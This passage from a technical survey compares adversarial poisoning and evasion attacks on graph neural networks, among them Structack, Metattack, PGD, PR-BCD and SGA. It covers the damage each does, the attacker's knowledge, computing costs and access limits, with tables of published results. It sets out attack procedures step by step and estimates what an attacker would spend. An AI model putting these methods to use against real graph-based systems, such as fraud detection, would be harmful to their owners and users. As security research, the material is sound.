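| Random edges | 72.64 | 80.56 | 82.24 | 83.57 | 85.90 |
| Structack, weakest version | 71.89 | 78.98 | 80.51 | 78.87 | 84.79 |
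| Structack, strongest version | 71.33 | 78.40 | 80.06 | 75.25 | 84.08 |
| DICE | 70.63 | 80.09 | 80.74 | 82.44 | 83.32 |
| MinMax | 68.95 | 78.45 | 83.39 | 85.02 | 84.97 |
| Metattack | 69.21 | 76.83 | 80.01 | 76.98 | did not finish |
| PGD | 63.80 | 75.15 | 80.17 | 83.28 | 82.58 |

Cora's test set has 1,988 papers. Random edges made the GCN misclassify about 57 more of them than on the clean graph, compared with 100 for Structack, 131 for Metattack and 165 for PGD.

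### The share of the damage that structure achieves

Dividing Structack's damage by that of the best informed attack shows how far an attacker gets with edges alone:

$$\text{share} = \frac{a_{clean} - a_{structure}}{a_{clean} - a_{informed}}$$

where $a$ is the GCN's accuracy. On Cora this is 5.04 / 8.29, or 61%. But random edges already cost the GCN 2.88 points, and they take no skill and almost no information. Replacing $a_{clean}$ with the accuracy after random edges removes this part and leaves 2.16 / 5.41, or 40%.

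| | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost to Structack | 0.57 | 5.04 | 5.05 | 19.41 | 2.43 |
| Points lost to the best informed attack | 8.10 | 8.29 | 5.10 | 17.68 | 3.93 |
| Share | 7% | 61% | 99% | 110% | 62% |
| Share after subtracting random edges | 15% | 40% | 98% | 126% | 55% |
| Share of Metattack's damage | 21% | 76% | 99% | 110% | – |

Citeseer's share goes up after the subtraction because the GCN was slightly more accurate with random edges than without them.

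These figures use the strongest version of Structack on each graph, which a real attacker could not identify in advance. Using the average of the seven versions instead changes the shares little, to 3% on Citeseer, 57% on Cora, 96% on Cora-ML, 102% on Polblogs and 53% on PubMed.

The choice of informed attack matters more. PGD is the strongest on Citeseer, Cora and PubMed, but Hussain and colleagues list it as needing the victim's parameters, so its lead over Structack may come partly from access to the model. Metattack requires as little knowledge of the victim as Structack does, so the last row of the table better measures what features and labels add.

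Extra information does not hurt an attacker, because anyone with features and labels could ignore them and run Structack. The share above 100% on Polblogs shows instead that Metattack and PGD used the features and labels poorly. The shares therefore describe particular algorithms and probably understate how much damage the extra information can add.

Hussain and colleagues describe Structack as comparable with the best informed attacks on most of the graphs. Its strongest version did more damage than the informed attacks in 10 of the 19 possible comparisons: all four on Polblogs, three of four on Cora-ML, two of four on Cora, one of three on PubMed and none on Citeseer. The claim is fair for Polblogs and Cora-ML, generous for Cora and PubMed, and wrong for Citeseer. The loss on Citeseer was 0.57 points, which is smaller than the margin of ±1.9 on the clean accuracy, so Structack may have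 done no damage. Hussain and colleagues showed that every version was significantly more effective than random edges, but they report no significance test against the informed attacks.

### Why the graphs differ

The share rises with the average number of edges a node has, which is 3.5 on Citeseer, 4.1 on Cora, 4.5 on PubMed, 5.7 on Cora-ML and 27.4 on Polblogs. Five graphs are too few to establish a rule, but one is plausible because Structack has to infer from the edges which nodes belong together. That is harder on a sparse graph, where many nodes are tied for the lowest degree and a single citation can greatly change the distance between two papers.

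Polblogs nodes also lack informative features, so the GCN has no other useful input when the edges are misleading. The dataset has only two classes, so about half of all random links join blogs of the same class and waste an edit. As these differences suggest, the choice of pairs matters more than on Cora. The two versions of Structack that pair nodes from weakly linked communities reduced accuracy to 75.3% and 75.7%, while the two that pair nodes by distance reduced it only to 78.1% and 78.9%. The communities probably correspond closely to the two political camps, in which case they reveal most of what the labels would.

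Citeseer's nodes, by contrast, have the most features of the five graphs, and random edges did no measurable harm, so the GCN seems to depend less on the edges there. PGD still caused a drop of eight points, which suggests that harmful edges exist but an attacker needs more than the graph's structure to find them.

Informed attacks often choose low-degree nodes, as Structack does. *GUARD* (2022) counted how often three targeted attacks, all guided by a surrogate's gradients, connected each node to their targets on Cora and PubMed. Most of the 500 most frequently chosen nodes had a degree of two or less, but the top 50 accounted for almost 90% of the choices on Cora and 80% on PubMed. Many nodes have a low degree, so degree alone would not identify the few dozen that these attacks choose most.

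### What labels tell the attacker about training

An attacker who has the labels can also tell which nodes the victim model will train on. *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective* (Li, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2023) reports that nearly all the edits made by gradient-based poisoning attacks fall around the training nodes. Yoon and colleagues' counts for Meta-Self on Citeseer show the same pattern. Structack has no information about which nodes are labelled. If 10% of nodes are labelled and Structack's choices are unrelated to the labels, only about 19% of its edits will touch a labelled node.

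Edits near the training nodes can spoil the weights the model learns. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction*, Wu, Chow and colleagues (2024) separated this effect from the direct harm of bad neighbours by testing each attack's edits in two ways: applied before training (poisoning) and applied only at prediction time (evasion). These are the GCN's accuracies in percent on PubMed, where it scores 86.15% without an attack. NEA is their name for Bojchevski and Günnemann's structure-only attack on DeepWalk.

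| Attack | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| NEA | 85.42 | 85.50 |
| DICE | 84.89 | 85.03 |
| PGD | 81.33 | 81.40 |
| GraD | 77.42 | 85.94 |
| Metattack | 78.07 | 86.67 |

Metattack's and GraD's edits do almost no harm to a model trained on the clean graph, so nearly all their damage comes from training on the edited graph. NEA, DICE and PGD do about the same damage whether the model is trained on the clean graph or the edited one.

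This suggests that knowing which nodes are used for training helps an attacker a great deal, perhaps more than knowing the labels. Zhan and Pei's test supports this, because Metattack did far less damage when the owner trained on nodes the attacker didn't expect. An owner who publishes some labels but trains on others might therefore weaken this kind of attack. It is still unknown how much a structure-only attacker would gain from the list of training nodes alone.

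### Stronger informed attacks widen the gap

Hussain and colleagues ran their experiment in 2021, before GraD and MetaDist existed, and it has no result for Metattack on PubMed. Later comparisons are less favourable to structure-only attacks.

Lin and colleagues compared SPAC with informed attacks at the same 5% budget. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to a GCN's error rate.

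| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAC (structure-only) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 10.6 | 20.2 |
| MinMax | 5.6 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 21.3 |
| Meta-Train | 10.6 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 8.4 |
| Meta-Self | 24.3 | 20.4 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| SPAC's share of Meta-Self's damage | 16% | 21% | 30% | 64% |

Relative to attacks that also use features and labels, structure alone achieves far less here on Cora and Polblogs than in the Structack experiment. On Cora, this is mainly because Meta-Self did 24 points of damage, while Hussain and colleagues' Metattack did less than seven. SPAC's 3.8 points are not far below Structack's 5.0. Lin and colleagues' training set has only 140 nodes on Cora, which probably makes it easier to spoil, and testing on the clean graph favours attacks that work through the weights.

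Wu and colleagues provide the widest comparison on larger graphs. They studied what happens when an owner shrinks a graph to speed up training, but first measured seven attacks on the full graphs. The attacker could see all the data and trained a surrogate GCN without knowing the victim's architecture. The table shows how many points of accuracy a GCN lost at a 5% budget, averaged over five runs. CS is a graph of roughly PubMed's size, and PRBCD is an attack by Geisler and colleagues designed for large graphs.

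| Attack | Cora | PubMed | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEA (structure-only) | 1.60 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DICE | 2.08 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| STRG-Heuristic | 4.99 | 1.42 | 0.65 |
| PRBCD | 2.95 | 2.76 | 3.48 |
| PGD | 5.86 | 4.82 | 3.72 |
| GraD | 7.80 | 8.43 | out of memory |
| Metattack | 9.60 | 8.08 | 10.18 |

Li, Liu and colleagues based STRG-Heuristic on their finding about training nodes. Wu and colleagues call the effects of STRG-Heuristic, DICE and NEA on the two larger graphs marginal. Metattack is about as strong on these graphs as on Cora.

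The gap between NEA and the better-informed Metattack widens as the budget grows. On PubMed, NEA lowered the score by 0.5 points at a 2% budget, 0.7 at 5% and 1.9 at 10%, while Metattack lowered it by 1.2, 8.1 and 23.4. An owner would hardly notice the difference at 2%, but at 10% Metattack causes about twelve times as much damage.

These results do not show that every structure-only attack fails on large graphs. NEA had already had little effect on GCNs in Xu and colleagues' tests. Structack lowered a GCN's score on PubMed by 2.4 points, nearly four times as much as NEA did here. DICE, which has access to every true label, also has little effect here.

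The 62% share for PubMed compares Structack with PGD, because Metattack did not finish. Structack's 2.4-point drop is only 29% of the 8.4-point drop that GraD caused in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The 29% is a rough figure, because the two experiments used different splits and different trained victims.

The same warning applies to comparing Structack with MetaDist, since the two do not seem to have been tested side by side. Peng and Xu used different splits and victims, and also let attackers change some labels. Taken at face value, the published losses put Structack's damage at about 32% of MetaDist's on Cora, 4% on Citeseer, 43% on Cora-ML and 71% on Polblogs. MetaDist's loss on Cora was 15.5 points.

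Metattack appears in both papers, which allows a check on these figures. On Cora, Structack did 76% of Metattack's damage in one experiment, and Meta-Self, a version of Metattack, did 49% of MetaDist's in the other. Multiplying the two suggests that Structack does about 37% of MetaDist's damage. The same estimate is 6% on Citeseer, 42% on Cora-ML and 71% on Polblogs. Both methods suggest that an attack using structure alone now does less than half the damage of the best informed attack on the three citation graphs. Polblogs is still an exception, but even there Structack no longer matches the best informed attack.

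### Attackers with some of the labels or features

An experiment could show directly how much features and labels add by withholding them from the attacker in steps and measuring the damage at each step. Few experiments do this, and none of those below goes all the way from complete data to edges alone.

For labels, Zügner and Günnemann report results for an attacker with 10% of the true labels and one with all of them. The table shows how many percentage points the remaining 90% added to a GCN's error rate, compared with Meta-Self. A negative number means the attack was weaker with all the labels.

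| Budget | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.8 | +0.9 | +2.2 |
| 5% | −3.5 | −0.4 | +3.1 |
| 10% | +0.3 | +1.5 | +2.8 |

The damage changes little as the share of labels the attacker knows rises from 10% to 100%, except on Polblogs, where the attacker has no features to help with guessing the rest. Labels also made a difference against a classifier trained on DeepWalk embeddings. With 10% of Cora-ML's edges changed, its error rate was 44.0% when the attacker knew all the labels and 37.0% when the attacker had to guess most of them. None of these runs tested an attacker who knew fewer than 10% of the labels.

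Guessed labels also worked well for attackers who change the training labels instead of the edges. In *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019), an attacker who guessed the labels of the unlabelled nodes chose exactly the same labels to flip as one who knew them on two classification datasets, apart from one case with the smallest budget. On two regression datasets, guessing made the attack only slightly weaker. The paper concludes that hiding the true labels does not protect the model, which fits the results for Metattack.

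For features, Yu and colleagues tested attackers with four different shares of the feature values missing. These are the accuracy points that a GCN lost at a 5% budget:

| Attack and graph | 7% missing | 9% | 21% | 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self, Citeseer | 2.17 | 1.69 | 2.82 | 0.57 |
| Meta-Self, Cora | 2.75 | 2.32 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
| Meta-Self, Cora-ML | 3.82 | 3.78 | 2.77 | 3.31 |
| DICE, Citeseer | 0.78 | 0.44 | 2.07 | 0.85 |
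| DICE, Cora | 0.81 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| DICE, Cora-ML | 1.10 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.55 |

DICE doesn't use features, so its results should not depend on how many are missing. They still vary by 1.6 points on Citeseer and about half a point on the other two graphs, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Given that noise, the damage from Meta-Self clearly declines only on Cora, from 2.75 points to 1.49. GraD falls from 2.30 to 1.55 on the same graph. The decline in these figures is modest and uneven, although Yu and colleagues say that existing attacks weaken substantially as more features go missing. The figures also don't include a result with complete features.

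Losing whole nodes weakens an attack more. Zügner and Günnemann tested an attacker who saw only 30% of the nodes but still had every training label. With the same 10% budget, this attacker did about a quarter as much damage to a GCN on Cora-ML as Meta-Self did with the full graph, and almost no damage on Citeseer.

The loss was smaller when the victim was a Column Network, another type of GNN. The attacker with the partial graph then did 63% of the full attack's damage on Cora-ML and 44% on Citeseer. The experiment removed features and edges together and confined the edits to the visible part of the graph, so it is unclear from the results which restriction mattered most.

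An attacker with a narrower goal may need to know much less of the graph. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) attacked LinLBP, which classifies nodes by spreading known labels along the edges. The attacker wanted positive nodes, such as fraudulent accounts, to be classified as negative. An attacker who knew 20% of the negative nodes caused nearly as many false negatives as one who knew the complete graph. The attacker with partial knowledge also knew the positive nodes and the edges between them and the known negative nodes. That part of the graph matters most for hiding the positive nodes, whereas a global attacker has no such small region to concentrate on.

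## Running time and memory

Metattack and GraD did the most damage to the larger graphs, but they need far more computing than Structack because they compute a gradient for every pair of nodes and retrain the surrogate after every edit. For Metattack, the amount of work is roughly

$$k \cdot T \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

where $k$ is the number of edits, $T$ is the number of training steps per edit (100) and the fraction is the number of node pairs. With a 5% budget, this gives about 78 billion steps on Cora and 43 trillion on PubMed. PubMed has only eight times as many nodes as Cora, but it has 63 times as many pairs and allows nine times as many edits, so the attack takes about 550 times as much work.

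### Why dense attacks run out of memory

An attack that considers every pair usually stores the whole adjacency matrix, with one number per entry. If each number takes 4 bytes, one such matrix needs

$$19{,}717^2 \times 4 \approx 1.56 \text{ GB for PubMed}, \qquad 169{,}343^2 \times 4 \approx 114.7 \text{ GB for OGB-arXiv}$$

Geisler and colleagues calculate that a list of the existing edges takes only 1.8 MB for PubMed and 23 MB for OGB-arXiv. But absent edges have no entries in that list, so the software computes no gradients for them. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, give the example of GradArgmax, an earlier targeted attack that can only delete edges when it runs on such a list.

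A dense attack also needs several matrices of this size: the original graph, the variables for the possible edits, the edited graph and its scaled version $\hat{A}$. It must also store the gradients, which are just as large, and the intermediate results needed to compute them. Geisler and colleagues put the total at around 20 GB for PubMed, or about 13 matrices, and around 1 TB for OGB-arXiv. Hussain and colleagues measured a similar 19.8 GB for a PGD run on PubMed. Their Metattack run used 58.4 GB, probably because it also has to go back through its training steps.

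### What Structack costs

Structack needs no gradients, so the computing resources it needs depend on how the attacker measures centrality and similarity. Hussain and colleagues list the following growth rates, where $n$ is the number of nodes, $m$ the number of edges, $k$ the budget and $t$ the number of repetitions, typically 100. $O(m)$ means growth in proportion to the number of edges.

| Measure | Used for | Time | Memory |
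|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | choosing nodes | $O(m)$ | $O(m)$ |
| Eigenvector centrality | choosing nodes | $O(m)$ | $O(n+m)$ |
| PageRank | choosing nodes | $O(tm)$ | $O(n+m)$ |
| Betweenness | choosing nodes | $O(nm)$ | $O(n+m)$ |
| Closeness | choosing nodes | $O(nm)$ | $O(n+m)$ |
| Communities | pairing nodes | $O(m)$ | $O(m)$ |
| Distance | pairing nodes | $O(km)$ | $O(m)$ |
| Katz similarity | pairing nodes | $O(tm)$ | $O(n^2)$ |

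Betweenness counts how many shortest paths run through a node, and closeness measures how near a node is to all the others. Computing either one requires a search from every node, so the running time grows with $nm$.

The time given for Katz similarity looks too low. On PubMed, $tm$ is about 4.4 million, but the result is a matrix with 389 million entries, so just writing it out takes more steps than that. Katz similarity is also slow in the measurements below.

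Hussain and colleagues ran the attacks with a 5% budget on an Intel Xeon E5-2630 machine with 256 GB of memory and a 16 GB Tesla P100 graphics card (GPU). The table covers four of the seven Structack versions they timed.

| Attack | Cora, minutes | PubMed, minutes | Cora, MB | PubMed, MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structack, degree and communities | 0.05 | 1.70 | 322 | 901 |
| Structack, degree and distance | 0.10 | 8.08 | 431 | 1,995 |
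| Structack, degree and Katz | 1.30 | 97.98 | 587 | 13,918 |
| Structack, betweenness and Katz | 5.12 | 379.00 | 626 | 13,918 |
| DICE | 0.07 | 3.07 | 1,623 | 773 |
| Metattack | 7.65 | unfinished after 3 weeks | 2,096 | 58,394 |
| PGD | 12.08 | 1,569.55 | 2,232 | 19,779 |
| MinMax | 13.03 | 2,645.87 | 2,243 | 20,554 |

On Cora, the fastest version of Structack took three seconds and Metattack took almost eight minutes, about 150 times as long. On PubMed, Structack took less than two minutes and PGD took 26 hours.

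The PubMed times exaggerate the difference because Metattack, PGD and MinMax did not fit into the GPU's 16 GB of memory, so Hussain and colleagues ran them on the much slower main processor. If Metattack's time on Cora grew by the factor of 550 calculated above, it would need about 70 hours on PubMed with a large enough GPU, which is far less than three weeks. Wu and colleagues obtained results for Metattack on PubMed in 2024, so the attack can be run on a graph of this size despite the unfinished run.

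DICE appears to need less memory on PubMed than on Cora, which makes no sense because PubMed is the larger graph. The memory figures probably include some software overhead, so small differences between them mean little.

### Less information does not mean less computing

DICE uses every node's label, which is more label information than Metattack needs, but it took only three minutes on PubMed because it just checks whether two labels match. The version of Structack that uses betweenness and Katz similarity needs only the graph's edges, but it took over six hours there, including 325 minutes to compute betweenness. On Cora, this version took two-thirds as long as Metattack.

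The slow measures did not do significantly more damage than the fast ones, so an attacker would choose degree and communities.

Other structure-only attacks can also need a lot of time or memory. The standard form of SPAC, like PGD, uses a value for every pair of nodes, and computing all the eigenvalues it needs takes time roughly proportional to $n^3$.

Even the fast version of Structack would scale poorly to much larger graphs. It finds the best pairs with the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of edits. On OGB-arXiv, a 5% budget allows 26 times as many edits as on PubMed, so this step could take about 18,000 times as long. A table of similarities between the two sets of 58,312 nodes would need another 13.6 GB of memory. Hussain and colleagues tested nothing larger than PubMed. An attacker could avoid the problem by pairing the low-degree nodes at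 random, which does somewhat less damage but takes almost no time.

### PR-BCD: a random sample of pairs

Geisler and colleagues found a way to keep PGD's gradients without the dense matrix. An attack may change only a small number of edges, so nearly all of PGD's variables end at zero and there is no need to store them. Their attack, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a random block of node pairs at a time:

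1. Draw a block of $b$ node pairs and give each pair a variable close to zero, which stands for the probability of flipping that edge.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss for these pairs only, and adjust their variables.
3. Scale the variables back to the budget with the same projection as in PGD.
4. Keep the pairs whose variables are still above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are above zero, drop the smallest so that half of the block is new.
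5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then stop drawing new pairs and fine-tune the remaining ones.
6. Use the final probabilities to choose a set of edits within the budget.

The extra memory grows with the block size $b$ and does not depend on the number of nodes. The block must be larger than the budget, which is easy to arrange. For OGB-arXiv, Geisler and colleagues used a block of 10 million node pairs, less than 0.1% of all possible pairs.

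| Graph | Pairs per block | GPU memory | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 1,000,000 | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s |
| PubMed | 2,500,000 | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
| OGB-arXiv | 10,000,000 | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |

The attack's 500 rounds come to about 13 minutes on OGB-arXiv. Elsewhere in the paper, Geisler and colleagues say that training the model and attacking it took less than two minutes in total. They explain that the slower figures include preparation and clean-up. They call the difference slight, but it is about a factor of six, though either time is short enough to be practical for an attacker.

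The search misses most good edits. Even if every round replaced almost the whole block, the search would cover at most about a quarter of OGB-arXiv's node pairs. This doesn't seem to matter much on small graphs. With 10% of Cora-ML's edges changed, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for PGD. There must be many harmful edges, so missing most of them barely weakens the attack. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, but running more rounds made up for some of the loss from using a small block.

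On OGB-arXiv, PR-BCD changed 5% of the edges and lowered a GCN's accuracy from 70.6% to 35.1%, while DICE lowered it only to 69.0%. But Geisler and colleagues tested PR-BCD as a white-box evasion attack, and retraining may undo much of the damage. In Wu and colleagues' poisoning test on PubMed, PR-BCD did only about a third as much damage as Metattack. PR-BCD needs little time and memory partly because it skips Metattack's most demanding computation, the effect of each edit on training.

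The next limit is the memory that the GNN itself needs. Geisler and colleagues also attacked Products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes whose dense adjacency matrix would take 24 TB. They needed a 32 GB GPU, mainly because training an ordinary three-layer GCN on that graph already takes about 30 GB.

### SGA: only the target's surroundings

A targeted attack can save even more. Information travels only two steps in a two-layer GCN, so most of the graph is irrelevant to a single target. Li and colleagues use this in their simplified gradient-based attack, SGA:

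1. Train a linear two-layer GCN on the whole graph.
2. Cut out the part of the graph within two steps of the target.
3. Find the class that the surrogate considers second most likely for the target. Nodes of that class are the candidates for new links.
4. Keep only the candidates with the largest gradients, as many as the budget allows.
5. Flip the best edge in this small graph, add any nodes that are now within two steps, and repeat.

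The surrogate's predictions are often so confident that its gradients almost vanish. SGA therefore divides the class scores by 5 before turning them into probabilities, which keeps the gradients large enough to use.

Li and colleagues estimate how much faster SGA should be than Nettack. When the attacker edits the target's own edges and the budget equals its degree, the estimate is

$$\frac{n}{d^2 + d}$$

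where $d$ is the average degree. On Citeseer this gives 134, close to the 120 that they measured. On PubMed, SGA took 0.02 seconds per target and Nettack took 39.5 seconds, almost 2,000 times as long. SGA also handled Reddit, a network of 232,965 posts, in about 12 seconds per target, while Nettack and GradArgmax both failed.

These figures make SGA look more efficient than it is, because the times leave out training the surrogate and the memory figures count only the stored graph. For example, Li and colleagues report 1,483 MB for GradArgmax on PubMed, which is exactly the size of one dense matrix at 1,024 × 1,024 bytes per megabyte.

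SGA's advantage also depends on the graph being sparse. On Reddit, where the average degree is about 100, the formula gives a speed-up of only 23. On another version of Reddit, with the same nodes but an average degree of 492, it gives less than 1. Two steps from a typical node could reach almost the entire graph, so working only on the node's surroundings would save nothing.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Disttack*, tested an attack on distributed training, where several machines train one model and share their gradients. The attack poisons the data on one machine. It searches only one step from each target and never adds edges, so it needs gradients only for existing edges and features. They report that it ran up to 90 times faster than SGA on the sparser version of Reddit and 17 times faster than Metattack on the denser one.

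The comparison with Metattack is hard to interpret. A dense matrix for Reddit would take 217 GB, so Zhang and colleagues presumably timed Metattack on smaller pieces of the graph. They also describe the factor of 17 as an average in one place and as the result for a single graph in another. Their attacker must also control the data on one of the training machines, which is an unusual kind of access.

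### Measurements from 2026

In their May 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues timed seven targeted attacks on the same cluster, which has NVIDIA A40 GPUs with 44 GB of memory each. The table shows the total time in seconds for 50 targets with one edit per target. The FGA attack computes a single gradient over all pairs of nodes for each edit.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
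| L¹D-RND | 0.17 | 1.81 | 11-fold |
| FGA | 0.36 | 13.68 | 38-fold |
| GOttack | 8.10 | 153.77 | 19-fold |
| SGA | 16.90 | 18.09 | 1.1-fold |
| Nettack | 19.72 | 423.84 | 21-fold |
| PGD | 110.86 | 4,114.65 | 37-fold |
| PR-BCD | 159.17 | 173.83 | 1.1-fold |

SGA and PR-BCD took hardly any longer on PubMed than on Cora, as expected from their designs. But on Cora they were slower than several attacks that search the whole graph, so they are worth using only on larger graphs.

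Computing a gradient over every pair of nodes can be fast. FGA needed less than 0.3 seconds per target on PubMed, which has 194 million pairs. PGD was 300 times slower because it repeats the calculation over many rounds. For an attacker with enough memory, running time therefore depends mainly on the number of rounds.

SGA's speed advantage over Nettack was also smaller in the benchmark than the factor of almost 2,000 in Li and colleagues' test. On PubMed, the benchmark found SGA to be 23 times faster with one edit per target and 89 times faster with five.

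Times from different papers can differ by even more. PGD took about 2 seconds per target on Cora here, while Hussain and colleagues' global PGD attack took 12 minutes on a GPU. One round of PGD should take about as long whether the attacker targets one node or all of them, so most of the difference must come from settings, code and hardware. Only times from the same paper can therefore be used to rank attacks.

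The benchmark's memory figures are less reliable than its times. Ngo and colleagues report 329 MB for FGA and 415 MB for PGD on PubMed, but a single dense matrix for that graph takes 1,555 MB. Both figures are also almost the same as on Cora, although PubMed's matrix is 63 times larger. They can't include all the memory the attacks used. On OGB-arXiv, FGA and PGD ran out of memory, as expected from the size of the matrix.

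The other five attacks did run on OGB-arXiv. These are the times in seconds for one edit on one target:

| Attack | Training the surrogate | Finding the edit |
|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | none | 0.1 |
| SGA | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| PR-BCD | 7.9 | 13.3 |
| GOttack | 12.8 | 615 |
| Nettack | 12.5 | 1,256 |

Ngo and colleagues stopped any experiment that took more than 120 hours. Only L¹D-RND, PR-BCD and SGA could be fully evaluated on OGB-arXiv within that limit, and SGA had the highest success rate of the three. The researchers conclude that most existing attacks can't be applied even to moderately large graphs.

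That conclusion is too strong for an attacker with a few targets. Nettack needs about 21 minutes for one target on OGB-arXiv, and a fraudster protecting one account could easily wait that long. The benchmark had to attack 50 targets in each of three runs, which would take Nettack about 52 hours with one edit per target. On PubMed, Nettack took about four times as long to make five edits as to make one. If the same ratio held on OGB-arXiv, the test would take more than 200 hours with five edits per target.

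Attackers may also need time to tune the surrogate. Ngo and colleagues tried 243 combinations of settings for each surrogate. If training with each combination took as long as training SGA's final surrogate on OGB-arXiv, tuning one surrogate would take about 16 minutes, while the search for the edit takes half a second.

Defences also take computing time. On PubMed, GNNGuard, which reduces the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes, trained in 4.4 seconds, while two other defences, RUNG and GCORN, took 71 and 77 minutes. The model's owner spends this time at every retraining. Ngo and colleagues could not complete their tests of RUNG and GCORN on PubMed with the resources they had.

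### What the runs would cost in money

Computer rental prices vary with the hardware and change quickly, so the table uses an assumed price of $1 an hour for every machine, which is easy to scale.

| Attack | Graph | Time | Cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structack, degree and communities | PubMed | 1.7 minutes | $0.03 |
| Metattack | Cora | 7.7 minutes | $0.13 |
| PGD, without a GPU | PubMed | 26 hours | $26 |
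| Metattack, without a GPU | PubMed | over 3 weeks | over $500 |
| PR-BCD, global evasion | OGB-arXiv | 13 minutes | $0.22 |
| SGA, one target | OGB-arXiv | 4 seconds | $0.001 |
| Nettack, one target | OGB-arXiv | 21 minutes | $0.35 |

Even at ten times this price, most of these runs would cost less than a restaurant meal. Owners therefore can't rely on computing costs to deter an attacker who has only a few targets or is attacking a graph the size of Cora.

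Memory is a harder limit than running time, because an attack that doesn't fit in memory can't run. But renting more GPUs can raise this limit too. A dense PGD attack on OGB-arXiv needs 1 TB, which would fill about 23 A40s. These would cost $23 an hour in total, and the attacker would have to write code that divides the matrix among them. On Products, the same approach would take thousands of GPUs.

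Time remains a serious obstacle for global poisoning with Metattack. Attacking OGB-arXiv with a 5% budget takes about a million times as much work as attacking Cora, according to the formula at the start of this section. At the speed Hussain and colleagues measured, the attack would take more than 15 years and cost about $137,000, even with enough memory. GraD and MetaDist also choose one edge at a time, so they have the same problem. An attacker could save time by making fewer edits or by flipping many edges after each round of training. Flipping 1,000 edges per round would cut the time to about six days, but the attacker would then choose most of those edges without knowing how the others had changed the model.

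## What it takes to make the edits and keep them hidden

The computing requirements given so far apply to an attacker who already has a copy of the graph and can edit the original without anyone noticing. On a real system, meeting these conditions may be harder than doing the computing.

### Reading a graph and editing it

Anyone can look up papers and their reference lists, but editing citation data is much harder. Adding a citation between two existing papers means altering a published reference list or the database that the owner copies. An attacker can write a new paper that cites anything, but cannot make one existing paper cite another, which is what most attacks on Cora require.

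Social and financial graphs are harder for outsiders to see. Banks do not publish their customers' loans, and many social network users hide their profiles and contacts. An outsider may still see parts of the graph. For example, *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) considers an attacker who learns some users' links by observing their neighbours. Members of a social network can make some edits more easily than in citation data, because they control their own profiles and can send friend requests. But they cannot add a friendship unless the other person accepts, and a borrower cannot add a loan without a lender.

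In most experiments, including those on Structack, the attacker can connect any two nodes despite these limits. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may be unable to do this, but say the assumption is necessary for studying how much different attacks can achieve.

The assumption that an attacker can edit any pair of nodes is a strong one. An attacker who controls 25 of Cora's 2,485 nodes, about 1%, could edit only 300 of the 3.1 million possible pairs if an edit requires control of both nodes, or about 62,000 (2%) if one is enough. At a 5% budget, Structack picks 253 pairs. If control of one node is enough and the 25 nodes are a random sample, the attacker could create about five of those edges. The attacker could instead search for the best edits among the available pairs, but the published damage figures come from attacks that could choose any pair.

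### Attackers with narrower access

Four studies limit what the attacker can change in existing data. In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020), the attacker can alter only a few nodes. In *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026), the attacker adds new nodes. *Devil's Hand* also studies an attacker who adds nodes, but in systems where users add noise to their data. In *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker edits text without changing any edges.

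| Study | What the attacker reads | What the attacker changes | Queries | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, Ding and Mei | edges, plus a rough idea of which features matter | features of 1% of the nodes | no | evasion |
| Ma, Trivedi and Koutra | edges and existing nodes' features | adds nodes with links and text | yes | poisoning |
| *Devil's Hand* | public settings of the privacy protocol | adds fake users, with one link to each target | no | poisoning |
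| Luo and colleagues | edges, texts and some labels | texts and labels of 1% of the unlabelled training nodes | no | poisoning, as a backdoor |

### Reaching only some of the nodes

Ma, Ding and Mei observe that an attacker on a social network may have a few bot accounts but is unlikely to control a celebrity's. They therefore bar the attacker from changing the best-connected 10% or 30% of nodes. The attacker picks 1% of all nodes from the rest and makes the same small change to the features of each.

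To choose the nodes, the attacker uses random walks. If $M$ holds the probabilities of stepping from one node to another, the score of node $i$ is

$$I_i = \sum_j \left[M^L\right]_{ji}$$

which adds up the chances that a walk of $L$ steps from each node $j$ ends at $i$. A node with a high score passes its features on to many others. Choosing the highest scores raised the victim's loss but added few wrong answers, because several chosen nodes often influenced the same neighbours. A corrected version therefore avoids choosing nodes whose influence overlaps.

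These are a GCN's accuracies in percent under the corrected version:

| Graph | No attack | Top 10% off limits | Top 30% off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.6 | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| Citeseer | 75.1 | 65.1 | 67.8 |
| PubMed | 85.7 | 77.3 | 80.3 |

Protecting more of the well-connected nodes reduces the damage by about a third but does not prevent it. When the best-connected 10% of nodes are protected, attacking randomly chosen nodes lowers the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 4.3 points, compared with 7.1 for the corrected version of the attack. The accuracy of JKNet, a seven-layer network, fell much further on Cora, from 86.2% to 52.7%.

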